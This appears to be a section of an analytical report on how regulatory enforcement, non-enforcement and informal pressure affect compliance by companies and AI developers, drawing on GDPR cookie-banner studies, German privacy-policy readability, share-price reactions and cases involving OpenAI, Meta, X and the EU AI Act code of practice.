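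Matched cases are biased toward famous products that operate in many countries, so they are weak evidence of how Korea treats a small domestic lender or how Changsha's officials treat a local app. For those companies, comparing a regulator with its own earlier record is safer, provided that it has kept the same units. The CAC's reports for the first phases of 2025 and 2026 nearly meet that condition. Japan's ministries don't meet it, because nobody publishes a count of how often companies comply after reading their guidance.

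## How enforcement and its absence affect developers

A developer has to infer the probabilities in the expected-penalty formula from what regulators do to other companies. Suppose a regulator fines a chatbot company for training on private messages. The fine will change a second company's conduct only if that company hears about it, recognises that it does something similar, and concludes that the regulator could act against it too. The company then raises its estimate of the expected penalty and compares it with the cost of changing the product. The process can fail at any step. Other companies learn nothing from a confidential settlement, and a developer with bank accounts in Europe learns little from Clearview's unpaid fines.

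Enforcement can also clarify what a vague rule requires. Shortly before the GDPR took effect in 2018, Meta rewrote its terms of service so that it could use people's data for personalised advertising under a contract instead of asking for consent. Zhou (2025) describes in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* how the Irish authority's draft decision accepted this, other authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board overruled Ireland. The resulting fines of 390 million euros came in January 2023. After that, a company could no longer believe in good faith that the same approach was legal, even if it saw little chance of being fined. Companies that change their conduct after a fine may therefore do so because they fear being fined, because the rule has become clearer, or both.

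### Signals of non-enforcement

Companies also learn from signs that a regulator will not act.

| Signal | Example | What a developer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn order | The FTC set aside its order against Rytr | The agency's current leadership does not object to this kind of product |
| Postponed date | The EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties | Waiting is legal until the new date, which could move again |
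| Grace period | South Korea promised not to fine anyone for at least a year | Breaches cost nothing for now, but fines may follow |
| Thin staffing | New York City added no resources for Local Law 144 | Even a willing regulator can pursue few cases |
| Silence | No public case has followed under California's SB 53 | Not much, unless the reason for the silence is known |

Companies can easily mistake a grace period for a sign that a regulator is passive. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gave websites six months to adapt to its new guidelines on cookies, the small files that let advertisers track people online. According to CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023), after the period ended on 31 March 2021, the authority ran 125 online checks and issued 94 orders to comply.

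A US president who wants less regulation has an incentive to leave a rule in place and stop enforcing it rather than repeal it. Deacon (2010), in *Deregulation Through Nonenforcement*, starts from the presumption that courts will not review an agency's refusal to prosecute. Repealing a rule, by contrast, requires a public procedure that courts do review. Deacon draws his examples from the George W. Bush administration and objects that the practice hides policy decisions from the public. He proposes that courts review rulemaking less strictly, so that presidents have less reason to avoid it.

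The presumption comes from the 1985 Supreme Court decision *Heckler v. Chaney*. *Accountability for Nonenforcement* notes that it protects even large changes in enforcement, but not a categorical programme of future non-enforcement. An agency that announces it will never apply a rule to AI companies is therefore easier to challenge than one that never opens a case. Never opening a case is the safest form of non-enforcement for the agency and the hardest for researchers to detect. The Rytr reversal was unusually open, since the FTC published an order and its reasons.

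Agencies also have respectable reasons to wait. A working paper by the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, discussed in Law & Liberty's *Regulate Now, Obey the Law Later*, lists limited resources, other priorities, missing information and concern about the economy. A developer usually can't tell which of these applies, or whether the agency has quietly given up.

### What a company learns from two silent years

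Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a rough idea of how much silence should matter. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its regulator is active. An active regulator brings a public case in a given year with probability 0.6, and a passive one with probability 0.05. The chance of a silent year is then 0.4 with an active regulator and 0.95 with a passive one. After two silent years,

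P(active) = (0.5 × 0.4²) / (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.95²) = 0.080 / 0.531 = 15 percent.

| What the company has seen | Chance that the regulator is active | Chance of a case next year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 33% |
| One silent year | 30% | 21% |
| Two silent years | 15% | 13% |
| Two silent years, then a case | 68% | 42% |

Suppose also that the company is the obvious target in a small industry, that a case would cost it 5 million euros, and that compliance costs 1 million euros a year. At the start, breaking the rule has an expected cost of about 1.6 million euros a year, so the company complies. After two years without enforcement, the expected cost falls to about 660,000 euros a year, and a company that cares only about money stops complying, even though the rule, the maximum fine and possibly even the regulator's intentions have not changed.

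A single case then has a large effect, because it is twelve times as likely under an active regulator as under a passive one. Even after three years without a case, one case would bring the probability that the regulator is active back to 47 percent, almost where it began. A regulator with few staff could therefore get a lot of deterrence from one well-publicised case every few years, if companies reason like this and the case survives appeal.

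A lack of public cases is weaker evidence that a regulator is inactive if active regulators do most of their work in private. If an active regulator brings a public case in only 20 percent of years, two years without one lower the probability that the regulator is active from 50 percent to 41. A lack of fines during the first year of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models should not have changed this probability, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone, however active it meant to be. The calculation also leaves out fines for old breaches. The Commission has up to five years to fine a model developer, so a company that stops complying in a quiet period may still be fined later.

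### Do fines change other companies' conduct?

The best evidence comes from privacy law, and much of it is about cookie banners, which anyone can inspect. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, followed 11,364 websites in 30 countries from September 2018 to September 2024. They replayed archived pages and used software to look for a button that rejects tracking. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, so refusing should be as easy as accepting. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share with both an accept and a reject button rose from 2.9 to 30.7 percent.

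Countries whose authorities had handled more cookie cases tended to have higher compliance, with a correlation of 0.42. Compliance correlated more strongly, at 0.62, with whether authorities had published guidance. The comparison covers only 23 countries, and the correlations could instead reflect greater concern for privacy in some of them. Slovakia had no recorded cases or guidance, yet 43 percent of its sites had a reject button by 2024, compared with an average of 32 percent. Dimova and colleagues suggest that enforcement in other countries may have affected Slovak sites.

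The timing in France is better evidence that fines matter. On 31 December 2021 the CNIL fined Google and Meta for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. By March 2022 an additional 16 percent of French sites had a reject button, and another 22 percent added one by September. Dimova and colleagues saw no similar jump after the CNIL issued its recommendation in 2020, well over a year before the fines, or after the grace period ended in 2021.

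This is probably the clearest example of general deterrence, in which fines change the conduct of companies that did not receive them, but the evidence has weaknesses. Only 81 French sites in the sample had a banner throughout, so each jump represents between one and two dozen sites. Some site owners may have copied the redesign Google announced in April 2022 rather than feared the CNIL. Compliance also rose across Europe in 2022, and again in 2024 without an obvious cause. One of the researchers, Vincent Toubiana, works at the CNIL.

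Among the 1,000 most popular sites in France, the share that placed more than six third-party cookies before the visitor had made any choice fell from 24 percent in January 2021 to 12 percent in August 2022, a drop of about 120 sites. The CNIL attributes this to its action plan, but its evaluation had no comparison group. If most of the 94 orders went to sites on this list, the orders could account for much of the drop without deterring any other sites.

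Large fines do not always have a lasting effect, even on the company that pays them. The CNIL had fined Google 250 million euros over cookies by 2022, and Google extended its new cookie banner to the whole EU. The CNIL fined Google over cookies again in 2025, although it says compliance in general is improving.

Private pressure can work similarly. In May 2021 noyb sent complaints to 500 websites using banner software from OneTrust, warning the owners before involving any authority. By August, 42 percent of the violations or sites, depending on how one counts, had been fixed, and no regulator had fined any of the owners over the complaints. Dimova and colleagues found that the companies selling banner software, which regulators seldom pursued, changed little on their own. The site owners, who faced the complaints and fines, made most of the improvements.

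### What happens when enforcement is weak

Germany offers a useful comparison because each state has its own data protection authority. All of them apply the same GDPR with very different budgets. Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer (2026), in *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance*, studied the privacy policies of 75,683 German firms from 2014 to 2021. The GDPR requires these policies to be in clear and plain language, so they scored each one by the length of its sentences and words:

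readability = 180 − average words per sentence − 58.5 × average syllables per word.

The average readability of privacy policies fell by 3 to 4 percent after the GDPR took effect, partly because firms had to disclose much more. The German text of the GDPR itself scores 8.8 for readability, against 36.4 for the average earlier policy. But firms complied better where the data protection authority had more money and staff, and in industries that had attracted more regulatory attention in the past. The study measured that attention using British case counts, assuming that German regulators had similar targets.

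The link between budgets and readability depends on statistical models in a companion paper and is not clear from the state ranking. Berlin, Bremen and Hamburg had the best-funded authorities per resident, but Bremen and Hamburg rank only in the middle for the change in readability. Gambato and colleagues also found no sizeable change between the GDPR's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018. That counts against the idea that companies adapt as soon as a legislature passes a law, at least for a duty as vague as this one.

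Tracking by European websites fell when the GDPR took effect and rose again within months, while regulators criticised the advertising industry but hardly fined it. The Bayesian example predicts this pattern. Another possible explanation is that websites switched off their trackers as a precaution and restored them after getting legal advice.

In environmental law, weaker enforcement has not always led to worse outcomes. Legal Planet's *What Happened to EPA Enforcement?* (2025) reports that the enforcement office of the US Environmental Protection Agency shrank from about 3,200 staff before the financial crisis to 2,400 under the first Trump administration. Inspections and penalties also fell, but pollution generally kept declining. Cleaner technology is one likely reason, since a company that has already bought better equipment has little to gain from removing it. An AI developer that has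 built a good testing system could likewise have little reason to drop it, but one that has to pay for new tests with every model would save money by skipping them.

Stronger enforcement against a few offenders can change how other firms behave. *When Threats Become Credible* (Blundell, 2019) studies an unexpected change in Florida, where regulators raised penalties for plants with the most serious violations. All of the state's plants cut emissions and improved compliance, including those that did not face the higher penalties. Because the change was unexpected, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the correlations between countries, though power plants are very different from AI laboratories.

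### Share prices

Investors' reactions show whether a fine costs a company more than the amount it must pay. Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, in *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, examined 25 announcements of GDPR fines up to the end of 2019. They used 120 trading days of data to estimate how each share normally moved with the market, then compared its actual return with the return this predicted. From the day of the announcement to three trading days later, returns were on average 0.96 percentage points lower than predicted. The difference had disappeared after ten days.

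The fines averaged almost 17 million euros and the estimated loss in market value averaged about 1.2 billion, but this comparison makes fines look far more powerful than they are. Alphabet alone lost 19 billion euros after its 50 million euro fine, nearly two-thirds of the total for all 25 events, and a company of that size can gain or lose as much for unrelated reasons. Ford and colleagues also tried ten periods and based their further analysis on the one with the largest fall, which tends to exaggerate the effect. The drop vanished in two weeks, so it probably doesn't worry many boards.

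*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) reports that web traffic from EU users fell by a further 5.1 percent relative to traffic from elsewhere after the announcement of the January 2019 Alphabet fine. The study does not separate the fine's effect from trends already under way, and it is about users, so it provides little evidence about how companies behave.

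### ChatGPT, Meta and X

The evidence on AI developers comes from individual cases rather than studies comparable to those on cookies. The clearest case followed the Italian authority's emergency order against ChatGPT in March 2023. While the service was offline in Italy, the authority published conditions for its return. OpenAI then gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, expanded its privacy notice and asked Italian users to confirm their age.

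OpenAI may have planned some of these changes anyway. In the same weeks, it gave users worldwide a way to turn off their chat history, and other European authorities had begun asking questions. But it probably would not have added an age screen for Italian users without the order. The pressure came from losing access to the market, since the fine came too late to have caused the changes.

In June 2024 Meta postponed training its AI models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the Irish authority asked it to, without an order. In *Agency Threats*, the legal scholar Tim Wu (2011) defends this sort of pressure. He argues that threats can be better than formal rules or cases when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear, but that they are much harder to justify in a settled industry. A regulator can revise a threat quickly, whereas a formal rule might lag behind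 the technology. Brito (2014) is more critical, pointing out that agencies often use informal methods to escape the checks on formal rulemaking and that some of their threats are unenforceable.

The Irish authority could have backed its request to Meta with a ban or a large fine. Meta was also under pressure from noyb, which had just filed complaints in 11 countries, and from the British regulator, which had raised concerns. This pressure delayed the training by about eleven months and led Meta to provide clearer notices and an easier way to object, but Meta still began the training in May 2025.

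X's conduct that summer is evidence against general deterrence, because informal pressure on Meta did not stop X from doing much the same thing. Meta's pause was public and the Irish authority was the lead regulator for both companies, but X kept training Grok on Europeans' public posts until the authority took it to court in August. X may have thought its legal position was better than Meta's, or its owner may have been more willing to fight.

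A company can also respond by keeping a product out of a market. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) gives the example of Meta, which declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. The AI Act was part of that uncertainty, but so was the dispute over training data. A company lobbying for looser rules also has a reason to blame regulation for its decisions.

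### Ten promises to the British regulator

The largest recent test of informal pressure on AI developers comes from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, which announced in October 2026 that ten companies had changed their data protection practices or promised to. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The commitments include clearer information about how personal data is used, better ways for people to exercise their rights and stricter assessments of safeguards. Earlier that year, in January, the ICO (2026) credited its work with changes to generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta.

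The evidence that the ICO caused the changes is incomplete, because the regulator is reporting its own success and some of the changes are still promises. Most of these companies also have to satisfy EU authorities under very similar rules, and might have made the same changes for them. The ICO had meanwhile opened formal investigations of X and xAI, neither of which is among the ten. The ten companies could see what might happen if they refused to cooperate, so the ICO's persuasion was backed by the threat of sanctions.

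Public Citizen's *Do administrative agency warnings encourage compliance with the law?* presents an article by the legal scholar Delcianna Winders, who found almost no published data on whether warnings work in general. She notes that under economic models of enforcement, warnings should have no effect because they carry no penalty. But a company that receives a warning learns that the regulator has detected its violation, which removes one of the uncertainties in the expected-penalty formula.

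### The code of practice before fines

Many developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models a year before the European Commission could fine anyone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in the summer of 2025, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Commission says most providers of the most advanced models have signed the code and are implementing it. This looks like evidence that an enacted rule can change conduct without enforcement.

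There are other explanations. Companies knew when fines would become possible, so they may have been responding to enforcement they expected. OpenAI did not explain how its safety work matched the code until the end of July 2026, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), which was published two days before the Commission's powers began. Signing also brought an immediate benefit, because the Commission treats signatories more lightly.

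The third explanation is that leading developers already did much of what the code asked for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks for testing and controlling their most capable models. Signing the code is weak evidence of what a company does afterwards. The report cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights.

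One way to separate these explanations is to look at a duty that most developers were not already meeting, such as the compulsory public summary of training data. Compliance with that duty was poor before the first formal requests. Even allowing for the later deadline for older models, developers seem to have adopted the code most readily where it matched their existing practice, which suggests that the year without fines changed their behavior less than the list of signatories implies.

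### What developers write and say

Smaller developers publicly document their work on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected the documentation pages of about 4.2 million models, datasets and applications in September 2026, just after fines became possible. Only 1,394 pages, or 0.033 percent, had a relevant mention of the AI Act. About four-fifths of those were statements about compliance or responsibility, often a sentence or two saying that the developer complied or that users were responsible for complying.

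This figure doesn't measure compliance, because many of the models probably fall outside the act's main duties, open-source models have a partial exemption, and a developer can comply without mentioning the law. But Mojica-Hanke and colleagues contrast how rarely developers mention the act with the GDPR, for which public statements of compliance are common. One developer labelled a project "uncertified" because no authority yet existed to certify it, which is a rare written example of a missing authority affecting what a developer does.

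The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, said they withdrew them partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act in 2026" and partly to tidy up their range of models. A company loses little by retiring old models, so the act may have affected the timing more than the decision itself.

Surveys and interviews of developers add little so far. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 people about the AI Act. If they failed to comply, twelve worried about legal and liability risks, ten about their reputation and eight about contracts. Seven spent less than ten hours a month on obligations such as the AI Act and the GDPR. With so few respondents, these shares could easily be very different across the industry, and "legal risk" could include customers' lawsuits as well as regulators' fines. The interviews in *Trust and Transparency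 in AI* (2025) suggest that many companies deal with AI risks only after something goes wrong, and the study concludes that the act's effectiveness depends on stronger enforcement. Neither source tests whether a particular enforcement action made a developer change a product.

The cookie findings may not apply to AI developers. A website owner can add a reject button in an afternoon, and anyone can check that it is there. Removing personal data from a trained model may require retraining it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer has done so. Fines should therefore have less effect when compliance is expensive and hard to verify. Because there are only a few leading developers, each may also learn more from its own conversations with a regulator than from enforcement against the others.

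The training-data summaries would allow a better test, because they are public and web archives record when they appeared. Researchers could compare how many summaries developers published before and after the AI Office's copyright requests of August 2026, looking separately at those that received requests and those that did not. If only the recipients published more, that would suggest that the requests work only on the companies that get them. If other developers also began publishing soon afterwards, and no deadline or new guidance explained it, that would be the first good evidence of general deterrence among AI developers.
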